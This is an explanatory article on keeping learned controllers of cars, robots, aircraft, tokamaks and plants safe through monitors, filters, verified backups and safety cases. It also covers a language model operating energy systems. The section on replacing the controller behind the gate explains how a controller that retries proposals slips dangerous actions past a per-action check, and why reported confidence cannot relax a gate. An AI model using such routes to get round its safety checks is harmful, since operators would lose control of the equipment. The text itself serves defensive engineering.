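Many such arrangements follow the **Simplex architecture**, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). An unproven controller normally runs the plant. A monitor tracks the plant's state, and a switching rule determines when a simple, verified backup controller takes over. Researchers originally proposed the design to try out new controllers and update software on running equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

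In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that has been verified. A checker uses the fast program's list unless the list is late or out of order. When controlling a plant, a computer often can't tell whether a command is right, but it can allow the command if the backup controller could recover from the resulting state.

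Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight-control software is complex and specific to that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses the older Boeing 747's control laws, which engineers had known for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise.

Zheng and colleagues point out that the backup doesn't have to do the same job as the learned controller. A delivery robot's backup, for example, might only bring the robot to a stop. A simple backup is easier to verify, but it may be able to recover from only part of the safe set. If a car's backup never brakes harder than 4 m/s², the car needs at least 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the backup has to take over earlier than one that brakes at 5 m/s². The switching boundary is therefore the edge of the region from which the backup can recover.

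### Where the switch has to come

A car at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop, but a monitor that switches to braking 40 m from a wall is too late. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks. At 40.1 m, the monitor does not switch. By the next check, the car is 38.1 m from the wall at 20.3 m/s, and even under full braking it hits the wall at about 5.6 m/s.

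The monitor has to allow for the worst that can happen before the next check. With T for the time between checks and b for the highest acceleration, the switching distance is

vT + bT²/2 + (v + bT)²/(2a).

In this example, the monitor has to switch at 2 + 0.015 + 41.21, or about 43.2 m. With 100 checks per second, 40.3 m would be enough. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 6.1 m, which raises the 43.2 m to 49.3 m.

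If the monitor can read the proposed action, it doesn't have to assume the worst one. When the learned controller proposes coasting, the car can continue until 42 m. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of rule for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The monitor predicts the state after the proposed action and checks whether any of several backup controllers could recover from it.

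Jäger and colleagues calculated the recoverable regions beforehand, separately for different curvatures of the path. On a left-hand bend, the monitor uses only the regions for left-hand bends, which together permit more states than a single region for every possible path would. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when a neural network trained by imitation steered it. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most.

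### Switching back

A monitor that returns control to the learned controller as soon as the danger has passed can switch too often. Suppose the learned controller raises the level in a tank by 1 cm per second, and above 9 m a backup lowers it at the same rate. If the learned controller takes over again just below 9 m, the pumps reverse about once a second. This rapid switching, called chattering, wears out equipment. If the backup keeps control until the level is down to 8 m, the pumps reverse only about every 100 seconds. The gap between the two thresholds is called **hysteresis**.

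Frequent switching can make a plant unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. Let x and y be two errors in a robot's motion. In one step, controller A changes (x, y) to (0, 2x), and controller B changes it to (2y, 0). Starting from (1, 0), controller A alone produces (0, 2) and then (0, 0), so both errors go to zero. But if the monitor alternates between A and B, the errors become (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0), and keep doubling.

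One remedy is to require a minimum time in each mode, which here would be two steps. The other is to prove that some measure of energy falls however often the controllers alternate. Jäger and colleagues return control only once the robot is inside a region where they have such a proof, and they also add hysteresis. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant called Neural Simplex, which is meant to avoid unnecessary switches by passing some information from the safe controller to the learned one.

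### Correcting an action instead of replacing the controller

A **safety filter** changes the learned controller's action only as much as necessary. Many filters use a **control barrier function**, h, which is zero or positive in the states the filter should keep the plant in and negative elsewhere. (Barrier certificates use the opposite sign.) The filter permits an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that engineers choose. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all.

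For the car, h can be the margin d − v²/(2a). If the car decelerates at u, the margin changes at a rate of −v + (v/a)u, so the condition becomes

u ≥ a(1 − αh/v).

With α = 1 per second, a car at 20 m/s may coast at 60 m from the wall. At 50 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 42 m it must brake at 4.5 m/s² or more. With α = 5 per second, it may still coast at 50 m and needs to brake at only 2.5 m/s² or more at 42 m. A larger α therefore interferes less with the controller but leaves less room for errors.

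In each cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. It minimises

(u − u_L)²,

where u_L is the learned controller's action, subject to the barrier condition and the limits of the brakes. For the car, the answer is simply the larger of u_L and the required braking. A robot arm with seven joints and several obstacles needs a numerical solver. If the action affects the motion linearly, the problem is convex and quick to solve. Otherwise, as Jäger and colleagues note, it is hard to guarantee that the solver finishes in time.

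Finding a valid function is difficult too. If engineers used the distance d alone as h, its rate of change would be −v, which doesn't depend on braking, so the filter would have nothing to correct. The conditions can also conflict. If avoiding the wall requires braking at 4 m/s² but a lorry close behind limits braking to 3 m/s², no action satisfies both conditions.

The value function V from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability already accounts for the limits of the brakes. The simplest filter using V executes the proposed action if the next state has a high enough value, and otherwise takes the safest action. A smoother version uses V as h in the barrier condition. How well either filter works depends on the accuracy of V, which is usually a neural network for systems with many variables.

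A **predictive filter** keeps a complete escape plan ready. In each cycle, it looks for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the learned controller's proposed action and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. It executes only the first action and then plans again. If it finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the old one. Suppose the car is 43 m from the wall and the learned controller proposes accelerating at 3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. The car could then no longer stop before the wall, so the filter reduces the acceleration to 2.45 m/s², the highest value that still lets it stop in time.

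*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* tests a related idea on a simulated robot arm with 14 state variables, a heavy load and an obstacle. Its controller plans a fraction of a second ahead, and every plan must end in the safe set, as estimated by a learned value function. The paper compares this controller with the same planner without that requirement, both on its own and with a value-function filter applied to its output. Each version made 100 attempts at each planning length.

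| Version | Planning 0.24 s ahead | Planning 0.6 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 53% safe, 10 ms | 84% safe, 23 ms |
| Planner with value-function filter | 80% safe, 18 ms | 82% safe, 32 ms |
| Every plan ends in the safe set | 80% safe, 34 ms | 88% safe, 35 ms |

Knowing the safe set helped most when the planner could plan only a short way ahead. But every version fell far short of the theoretical guarantee. In 72 of the new controller's 83 failures across all planning lengths, the solver failed to satisfy the safe-set condition even though the arm was still in the learned safe set. Computing times also varied so much that some cycles must have exceeded the available 40 milliseconds. On a real arm, the new controller avoided a virtual obstacle in eight of ten trials, compared with four for the filter and three for the planner alone.

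The methods compare as follows. The times come from different machines and tasks, so they show only rough magnitudes.

| Method | Work in each cycle | Main reason for excess caution | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | One prediction and one comparison, well under 1 ms on average | The backup can recover from only part of the safe set | The backup works throughout its region |
| Control barrier function | One small optimisation | The function covers only part of the safe set, or α is small | The function is valid and an allowed action exists |
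| Value-function filter | A neural network and a small optimisation, 7 to 10 ms for the robot arm | The value function is too low in some states | The value function is accurate |
| Predictive filter | A plan over many steps, about 30 ms for the related controller | The known safe end states are few | The solver finds a plan, or the old plan still works |

Engineers can also gradually blend the learned controller's actions with those of the safe backup, which avoids sudden changes. But if the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, an equal blend drives straight into it. Jäger and colleagues also consider blends hard to certify.

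### Evidence from aircraft

The best-documented flight evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over a fighter jet when it is about to hit the ground. Here the human pilot plays the role of the unproven controller. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into terrain, which can happen when a pilot loses consciousness or becomes disoriented.

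The system locates the aircraft by GPS, compares its projected path with a digital terrain map, and automatically pulls it up at the last moment. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s would lose roughly 300 m of height in a 5 G pull, plus 140 m for each second it needs to roll upright first. The height lost corresponds to the car's stopping distance. The U.S. Air Force requires the system to act only when it has to, because early interventions would disrupt low-level flying.

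The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved.

Such counts depend on judging what would have happened otherwise. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin considers only one definite. Even the lower counts are strong evidence that a simple backup can rescue an aircraft whose controller has stopped working.

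They are weaker evidence for learned controllers. A pilot rarely flies towards the ground by mistake, but a controller trained for speed may reach the boundary on every flight, so small errors in the boundary would matter far more often. *GURU* (2026) cites work that applies runtime assurance to flight control and spacecraft autonomy. Jäger and colleagues' experiments with a learned controller used a real robot, but its top speed was 1.5 m/s.

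### Replacing the controller behind the gate

Auto GCAS doesn't need a new safety argument for every pilot. Engineers often retrain learned controllers, and they would like to do so without needing a new safety argument each time. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (September 2026) worked out when a safety argument for the gate (the monitor or filter that admits actions) remains valid after any change to the controller.

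A common design fails this test. Suppose the gate examines each proposed action separately and wrongly admits 5% of the dangerous ones. If all the proposals are dangerous and the controller keeps trying until one passes, the chance that a dangerous action gets through is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

after k independent tries. That is 40% for ten tries and 92% for 50. The controller doesn't need to be malicious, because many modern planners routinely generate several proposals and retry after a rejection.

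Wan and colleagues prove that the gate must instead control the risk for the whole set of actions it would admit. If there is at most a 5% chance that this set contains any dangerous action, then 5% is also the limit for any controller, however often it retries. Over a whole run, the probability of a failure is at most

Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + …) + η.

Γ is the chance that the true state ever leaves the gate's estimated range. Each ε is the chance that the gate miscalculates the set of safe actions at that step, and η is the remaining risk in the design, including the backup. Even if ε is only one in a million per check, the ε values add up to 3.6% in an hour at ten checks per second. Each ε is zero if the gate uses a correct, fixed calculation instead of random samples.

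The result holds only if all of the controller's commands to the actuators pass through the gate. The gate also must not relax its check when the controller reports high confidence, because a new controller could report high confidence every time. The error rates must also hold however the controller behaves. Checking a safe set only with random samples doesn't ensure this, since a new controller might spend all its time in the few states that the set wrongly includes.

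The analysis is purely mathematical and takes the set of safe actions and the proof for the backup as given. Still, engineers can use it to see what they have to recheck after retraining. If the conditions hold, a worse controller only causes more handovers to the backup. But if the backup stops the car in the middle of a motorway, the proof also has to cover the risk of stopping there.

### When the state is uncertain

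A gate works with an estimate of the state. If the measured distance can be wrong by 2 m and the measured speed by 0.5 m/s, a reading of 20 m/s means the car may be travelling at 20.5 m/s and be 2 m closer than measured. The switch then has to happen at about 47.3 m instead of 43.2 m. Engineers also have to consider all the errors together. If 13 independent variables each have a 95% chance of being within their range, the chance that all of them are is only 51%.

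Some uncertainties can't be solved with a larger margin alone. Suppose coasting is safe on a dry road but not on ice. Let p be the chance that the gate permits coasting on ice and q the chance that it forbids coasting on a dry road. Wan and colleagues prove that

p + q + δ ≥ 1,

where δ measures how well the sensor readings distinguish the two roads, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If the readings are the same on both, a gate that permits coasting on 95% of dry roads also permits it on at least 95% of icy ones. With δ = 0.6 and p limited to 1%, the gate has to forbid coasting on at least 39% of dry roads.

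Engineers can avoid the dilemma by ruling out ice in advance, for example by not operating the car in freezing weather. They can also allow only actions that are safe on both roads, and hand over to the backup when no such action exists. Better sensors raise δ, which makes the gate less restrictive.

### When the backup can't help

The backup may have no safe action left if the switch comes late, a component fails or a disturbance exceeds the assumed range. Several backups help because each can recover from different states. They should also differ in design. *GURU* notes that identical copies of software share the same faults, which is a major concern in nuclear plants. If the controller and its backup share a sensor or power supply, a single failure can disable both.

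Outside the region where a verified backup works, attempting a recovery is still better than doing nothing. Robertson and Manghwani (2022), in *Assured Autonomy Using Dynamic Monitors and Simulation*, trained a recovery controller for a simulated quadcopter that a gust has tipped over. The built-in controller can't recover from this even at a great height. The learned controller can either turn the quadcopter upright or stabilise it upside down with the rotors in reverse, which can be faster. Near the ground, it may be best to fly upside down first, climb and then turn upright.

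The handover back to the built-in controller matters here too, because that controller would crash an upside-down quadcopter. Since some states remain unrecoverable, and the project ended before Robertson and Manghwani could show that the learned recovery also works on a real machine, it is a last resort and does not replace a verified backup.

### Filters that learn failure from camera images

A robot that clears a kitchen table has no ready-made list of numbers for its state, and no formula describes a failure such as a spilled drink. Recent filters therefore learn a value function from camera images. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) combines two camera views, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction such as "avoid the milk box". A neural network estimates how close the robot will come to a failure if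 it takes the proposed action and then acts as safely as it can. If the estimate is too close to failure, the filter looks for a similar action with a safer estimate.

In a simulated task where the robot had to move a block past obstacles, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76% to 46%, but the share of successful runs also fell, from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, the collision rate fell only from 84% to 72%. It was 48% when the filter received the exact positions of the objects instead of images, so much of the error probably came from interpreting the images. The filter also samples several actions and accepts one that passes its learned test, which exposes it to the selection problem that Wan and colleagues describe.

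During the filter's training, the simulator measured the distance to the obstacles. For failures that are harder to measure, a vision-language model could label the images. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 250 images that showed a failure and 250 that did not. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures, and two models labelled every image as safe. Newer models may do better, but a filter trained on these models' labels would learn their mistakes.

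In *CrossSafe*, the same researchers trained one filter for several two-armed robots. In simulation, it reduced the collision rate from 64.1% to 39.8% on robots used in its training and to 49.8% on other robots, though one of those other robots collided more often. The calculation took 73 milliseconds, but the robots needed a new action every 40. These filters can reduce accidents where engineers have no better method, but collision rates of 40 to 70% are far too high for a filter to be the only protection.

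### States outside the studied range

All these methods assume that the plant still behaves as it did when engineers calculated the boundary. A monitor can test this by checking whether the state lies within the range they studied and how far it is from the nearest simulated or recorded state. But readings can look familiar despite a danger such as ice, so the monitor should also compare the plant's response with the model's prediction.

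Suppose the car brakes gently at 2 m/s², but ice limits it to 1 m/s². After 0.1 seconds, the car has slowed by 0.1 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s, and measurement noise can easily hide the difference. After one second, the difference is 1 m/s and easy to detect, but the car has travelled almost 20 m. A monitor that reacts sooner therefore raises more false alarms, but waiting longer requires a larger margin.

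The comparison also provides no information until the car brakes, which may be too late on ice. The controller can avoid this by briefly testing the brakes at low speed before it relies on them.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) proposes a set of models, each valid for particular conditions. When a car moves from dry asphalt to a slippery patch, the dry-road model's errors should grow and a slippery-road model should take over. If no model fits, the monitor hands control to the backup. The paper presents this sequence as a hypothesis, not a test result.

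The right response to an alarm depends on whether engineers have studied the new condition. If they have, the monitor can switch to the safe set for it, such as the one for wet roads. If they haven't, the backup's region may also be wrong, because they calculated it with the same model. The backup should then rely on as few assumptions as possible and head for a state that is safe without further control. A car can slow down and stop, and a drone can land if it has enough height and power. A power grid can't stop, so its operators have to reduce the load on its lines and return to an operating point they have already checked.

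## What evidence has been enough to let learned controllers run real equipment?

Engineers have let learned controllers run real equipment without proving them safe or fully mapping the critical states. In the best-documented cases, modest evidence was enough because a failure would have cost little or a backup could take over in time. Equipment whose failures are expensive and hard to contain needs stronger evidence.

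### Tokamaks

The most detailed records come from **tokamaks**, ring-shaped fusion research machines in which magnetic coils hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, away from the walls. Physicists know the main ways a plasma fails. Stretching it vertically helps it hold heat but makes it unstable, so a small drift up or down grows exponentially until the coils correct it or the plasma hits the wall. The plasma can also collapse suddenly, an event called a disruption. The teams behind the experiments below knew these dangers and their coils' limits, but relied on simulators and stated limits instead of calculating a safe set.

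In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) let a neural network set the voltages of all 19 control coils of TCV, a Swiss research tokamak, 10,000 times per second. No person could have stepped in, since an uncorrected drift in the most unstable plasma would have grown by about 15% between two commands and fourfold within a millisecond.

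The network learned in a simulator, starting from states reconstructed from earlier experiments. The team varied the plasma's resistance and pressure within ranges taken from measurements. A simulated run ended with a large penalty if it exceeded a limit, such as the maximum coil current, or entered a region where the team knew the simulator was inaccurate. The network also learned to avoid a fault of the real power supplies, which could get stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction.

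On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed it over at a preset time to the network, which needed no further tuning. In the first test, the network's typical error was 0.62 kA in the plasma current, with targets of up to 150 kA, and 0.75 cm in the plasma's shape. The team had aimed for accuracy of 5 kA and 2 cm. But the network had learned its limits from penalties, which don't guarantee that it will stay within them.

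*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation, and new experiments on TCV confirmed the improvement. By 2026, another group, which included five members of the 2022 team, was using a more cautious design on the same machine. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026), the network only supplies target currents for the shaping coils. Classical controllers produce those currents, keep the plasma in position and enforce the operating limits. Wang and colleagues cite machine protection and the step from simulation to the real machine as concerns with the earlier approach. Even with the extra layer of control, the new design shaped the plasma more accurately than TCV's standard procedure.

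Engineers can also use a learned model to plan control actions in advance, without running it in the real-time control loop. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to 311 recorded discharges, used it to plan how to shut the plasma down, and tested the plans on the TCV tokamak.

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. The team limited the consequences of a failure by having its networks take over at the tail end of discharges, so that the tests would not affect other experiments. In the first test, a separate fast controller helped to hold the plasma's vertical position. In the next, the network ran for longer than any of its training runs,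 and the quality of control did not change when the team switched the fast controller off partway through.

In the same test, an error grew outside the training conditions. The plasma received more heating than in the reference discharge, and its outer edge moved much closer to the wall. Later networks, trained on a wider range of temperatures and densities, kept the average shape error within 1.5 cm even when the heating changed.

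### A limit that caused a failure

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used a learned controller on DIII-D to avoid tearing instabilities, one cause of disruptions. In a tearing instability, the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma break and reconnect. Detailed calculations of when this happens are too slow for live control, so the team trained a neural network on past discharges to estimate the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. They then used this network as the simulator for training the controller.

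The controller set only two quantities, the total power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape. Conventional software turned these into commands for the coils and the individual beams. The controller's reward equaled the plasma pressure while the estimated likelihood of tearing stayed below a threshold, and was negative otherwise.

Seo and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The plasma survived to the planned end with the two higher thresholds, but it disrupted with the most cautious one, 0.2. About 300 milliseconds before the disruption, the model predicted the instability and the controller tried to reduce the beam power. However, the power was already at the minimum that engineers had set to keep the plasma in its high-performance state. The controller had been trained without this limit.

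A safe set depends on which actions are available, so a limit added after training can make a previously safe state unrecoverable. Engineers therefore need to include every protective limit in the simulator. The experiment also shows that a low threshold for one risk doesn't make a controller cautious overall, because this controller kept pushing the power towards the limit and had no margin left when it needed it.

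### Newer tokamak results

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a controller for a machine that often lost vertical control of its plasma. In an earlier series of 251 discharges, 95 ended in a disruption, and uncontrolled vertical movement caused 77% of those. The team trained the controller in a simulator built from recorded discharges and compared it there with two conventional controllers under the same coil limits. The learned controller then took over in more than ten real discharges and held the plasma steady each time. In seven representative discharges, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, about the same as the existing controller's, with less effort from the coils.

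This is good evidence that the controller works, but not that it prevents disruptions. Ten takeovers without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 26% per takeover. Vertical movement had ended about 29% of the earlier discharges, and each takeover covered only part of a discharge.

A simulator can provide many more trials. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) maps where one controller works in a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The controller had to raise the current in a small plasma touching the inner wall, then separate it from the wall and hold it in a new shape. The team tested 1,024 targets spread evenly over 11 quantities.

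The controller reached the new shape in 86% of the runs and still held it at the end in 58%. For target currents up to 300 kA, it held the shape to the end in almost three-quarters of the runs, but above 300 kA it did so in only 28%. Two quantities predicted most of the failures to reach the new shape. With I for the target current in kiloamperes and r for the plasma's minor radius in centimetres, success was likely if

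r > 0.204 I − 37.8.

The plasma radius must therefore be at least 23 cm at 300 kA and 34 cm at 350 kA. Such a map helps operators choose targets, but it describes only one controller, not the safe set. Adishchev and colleagues believe the targets beyond the line are physically or technically infeasible. If so, a better controller would fail there too. Testing other controllers on the same targets would be one way to check this.

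### A chemical plant, a data centre and a fighter aircraft

Industrial operators have let learned controllers run for much longer, on slower equipment. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a controller trained by reinforcement learning run a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 days. Experienced operators had set this column's valves by hand because conventional automation could not handle it, so they held much of the knowledge about its dangerous conditions. The controller learned in a plant simulator, and the companies checked it against past operating data before using it. The plant's staff could take back control of the valves. After almost a year of stable operation, the plant adopted the controller permanently in 2023. Yokogawa and Aramco announced in 2025 that several controllers of this type were running at a gas plant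 in Saudi Arabia.

From 2016, Google used learned models to recommend cooling settings to its data centre staff. In 2018, the system began changing the settings itself every five minutes. It was trained on recorded sensor data, and Google kept it within a narrower range than the equipment allowed. It discarded actions whose effects it predicted with low confidence, and the local control system checked the rest against a separate list of limits. Operators could switch back to conventional control at any time. Servers warm up slowly enough for operators to step in, but a plasma would be lost long before anyone could react.

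The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified to test new flight software. Between December 2022 and September 2023, it made 21 flights with learned controllers trained in simulation, including mock combat against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could take over but did not need to during the combat tests. The F-16's basic limits were well known after decades of flight. In 2025, the companies Saab and Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter with a learned combat controller, again with a safety pilot on board.

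The X-62A's teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those 21 flights, so they could not have built up a long safety record for each version. Because the pilots and the aircraft's limits guarded against failures in every version, evidence that these protections worked mattered more than evidence for any one controller.

The column's record also can't rule out occasional failures. By the rule of three, 35 days without a failure are consistent with a rate as high as one every 12 days, and a full year without one is consistent with a rate as high as one every four months. Such rates may be acceptable if a failure means an operator takes over and some product is wasted, but not if each failure causes an explosion.

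### Language models as plant operators

Each controller above learned a single job. In *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to operate three systems. It receives text specifying the system, its current state and the desired power, and outputs an explanation and a numerical command. The team trained it on 24,000 operating records, with explanations written by another language model.

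Two of the three systems, a 250 MW nuclear reactor and a steam turbine, were simulated. The only real equipment was a small bench rig in which a pump drives water through a tiny turbine. Its output was at most about 14 milliwatts.

| System | Requests | Range of target power | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor (simulated) | 4,500 | 20 to 240 MW | 0.75 MW |
| Turbine (simulated) | 1,200 | 60 to 218.4 MW | 0.49 MW |
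| Bench generator (real) | 455 | 0.05 to 12 mW | 0.41 mW |

The joint model was about as accurate as models trained separately for each system. On the generator, it ran for 53.6 minutes and used new measurements to correct itself. The average error fell from 0.62 mW on the first request after each new target to 0.35 mW on the fifth. A second, slightly larger language model had an average error of 0.21 mW on the same sequence. A software interlock would have stopped the first run at 10 psi, but the pressure never exceeded 3.21 psi.

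These results show that a language model can turn a request into an accurate command under normal conditions, but they provide little evidence about critical states. The rig is so harmless that the team could record its behaviour over the pump's full range, which nobody could do with a power station. The reactor and turbine tests used the same kinds of simulator that had produced the training data, so they could not reveal errors in those simulators. Lee and colleagues list faults, emergencies and long-term reliability among the topics for later work.

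The turbine test also left out the most difficult power levels. At 150 MW, the feedwater flow can vary by 51.5 kg per second and stay valid in the simulator. This range shrinks to 3.6 kg per second at 219.5 MW and to 0.2 at 224.5 MW. The evaluation stopped at 218.4 MW. In a separate set of 50 requests above that level, 39 of the joint model's commands fell outside the valid range. Lee and colleagues rightly note that this is a limit of the simulator and not a failure of a real plant. Still, the model was accurate where the valid range was wide and usually missed it where it was narrow, and a controller near the edge of a safe set faces the same difficulty.

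The explanations are meant to help an operator review each command, but in the generator test the program applied every command immediately. The figures in the explanations were mostly accurate. The closing assessment, however, was identical in all 4,500 reactor responses, as it had been in the training data, so an operator would learn nothing from it about a particular command. The study did not test whether the explanations reflect how the model chose its commands or whether they help operators.

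The model took almost five seconds to produce a command, about 100,000 times the TCV network's time limit. A car at 20 m/s would travel nearly 100 m in that time. Language models this slow could therefore only control slow equipment or choose targets for a faster controller to follow.

Zheng and colleagues proposed a design in October 2026 in which **foundation models**, large general-purpose models such as language models, help build cyber-physical systems but "do not directly control" them. Such a model can interpret camera images, draft safety requirements or suggest test scenarios. Other software checks its output wherever engineers can define what is correct. For each connection between a learned part and the rest of the system, a written contract states the conditions the part needs, such as sensor quality and response time, and what its output should look like. If the conditions don't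 hold, the part has to report that the answer is unknown.

The generator study doesn't refute this argument, because Zheng and colleagues don't deny that such models can work well in normal operation. They are concerned that nobody can completely specify or analyse the models' behaviour. Size makes this problem worse, and the first model in the generator study has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the image classifier for which verification tools solved all 18 competition problems.

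But their design does allow a learned controller to run a plant if a monitor and a verified backup limit it. A language model's command to a pump is a single number, and a gate can check that number as easily as one from a small network. A complete ban on direct control therefore seems stricter than necessary for slow equipment with a gate that holds for any controller. The case for a ban is much stronger for the gate and the backup, since nothing else would catch their mistakes.

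### Who accepts the evidence?

A developer's confidence is not enough to justify letting a learned controller run equipment that could injure people. In many industries, developers present a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that this approach works only if developers define the operating environment and the system then runs in similar conditions.

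For the car and the wall, the main claim could be that the car never hits the wall at speeds up to 20 m/s on dry or wet roads. It depends on smaller claims, which a reviewer can challenge separately. For example, braking tests support the claim that the brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s², sensor tests support the claim that the distance sensor is never wrong by more than 2 m, and a proof supports the claim that the gate brakes in time if both are true. The braking claim is false on ice, so the safety case doesn't cover icy roads, however well the controller performs.

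"Safe enough" means that the risk, the combined frequency and severity of harm, stays below a level that society tolerates. The National Academies note that this level depends on the use, so a military aircraft may carry more risk than the same aircraft in commercial service. Engineers express the required reliability as a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. Traffic lights might need level 1, while electronic flight controls would need level 4.

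The international standard IEC 61508 limits the rate of dangerous failures at each of these levels. A safety function that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at level 1, and fewer than one per 100 million hours at level 4. By the rule of three, showing this from operation alone would take 34 years without a dangerous failure at level 1 and 34,000 years at level 4. No learned controller has such a record, and retraining would restart the count. A simple safety function outside the learned controller can meet the requirement far more easily.

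### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act covers AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) summarises the duties, which include documentation, robustness, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The Act doesn't prohibit fully automatic operation, but competent people must be able to oversee the system. Where appropriate, the system must also have built-in limits that it can't override.

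For these infrastructure components, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. This is a weak point, because the company that wants to sell the system also judges the evidence. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

In aviation, an authority has to approve the design. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance for machine learning in 2024 and proposed its first detailed AI rules in November 2025. Under the 2024 guidance, applicants should define the range of operating conditions and show that their data cover it. The guidance doesn't yet cover systems that keep learning in service or reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the controllers described here.

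*ISO/IEC TR 5469*, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers AI in safety functions and includes the option of placing conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. *ISO/IEC TS 8200* covers whether people can observe a system, interrupt it and take control in time. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia and several other countries published joint guidance on AI in **operational technology**, the computers that run industrial equipment. The guidance recommends human oversight and a safe fallback, and warns against letting language models make safety decisions.

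| Document | Range of conditions | After a change | Maximum failure rate for the learned part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Data must suit the setting in which the system will be used | New assessment after a "substantial modification" | None |
| EASA guidance (2024) | Applicant defines the range and shows that the data cover it | Model stays fixed in service, so a new version is a design change | None specific to AI |
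| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Describes methods, sets no requirement | Describes methods, sets no requirement | None |
| Joint guidance (2025) | Test before deployment | Keep monitoring and validating the model | None |

None of these documents states how many operating conditions engineers must study or how close to the boundary they must test, so two developers can meet the same requirement with very different amounts of testing. A single number for all equipment would make little sense, since a pump and an airliner need different evidence. Each safety case should therefore state its own numbers, such as the share of the operating range tested and the failure rate that the tests rule out.

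Human oversight also depends on how much time there is to act. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish between systems that need a person's approval before they act and systems that a person monitors and can interrupt. They recommend approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service after an outage. Balancing a grid within milliseconds has to be automatic, so its safety must come from the design, and a rule that merely requires "human oversight" would add little protection.

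### What to test again after a change

Learned controllers and the equipment around them change often. The National Academies warn that small changes to the training data, the model's parameters or the surroundings can have very large effects on a system's behaviour. They found little in research, standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate learned components within a larger system or in operation.

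A safety case shows which claims depend on the part that changed. If the car gets new tyres, engineers have to repeat the braking tests and recalculate the boundary, but the sensor tests remain valid. If they retrain a network behind a gate that works for any controller, they mainly need to check whether the new network performs its task. Without such a gate, retraining invalidates most of the evidence.

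At DIII-D, for example, each learned shape controller works with only one wiring of the coils, and operators sometimes change the wiring between discharges. Subbotin and colleagues can train a new controller in less than a day on a small computer cluster, but that controller will never have run on the real machine. As training gets faster, testing will take up a growing share of the work, and engineers will be tempted to skip it for changes that look minor.

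The EU AI Act offers one way to reduce the repetition. Changes that the provider planned and included in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A provider could, for example, describe how it will retrain a controller each month, which tests every new version must pass and which limits will stay fixed. This weakens the evidence unless the tests include the critical states.
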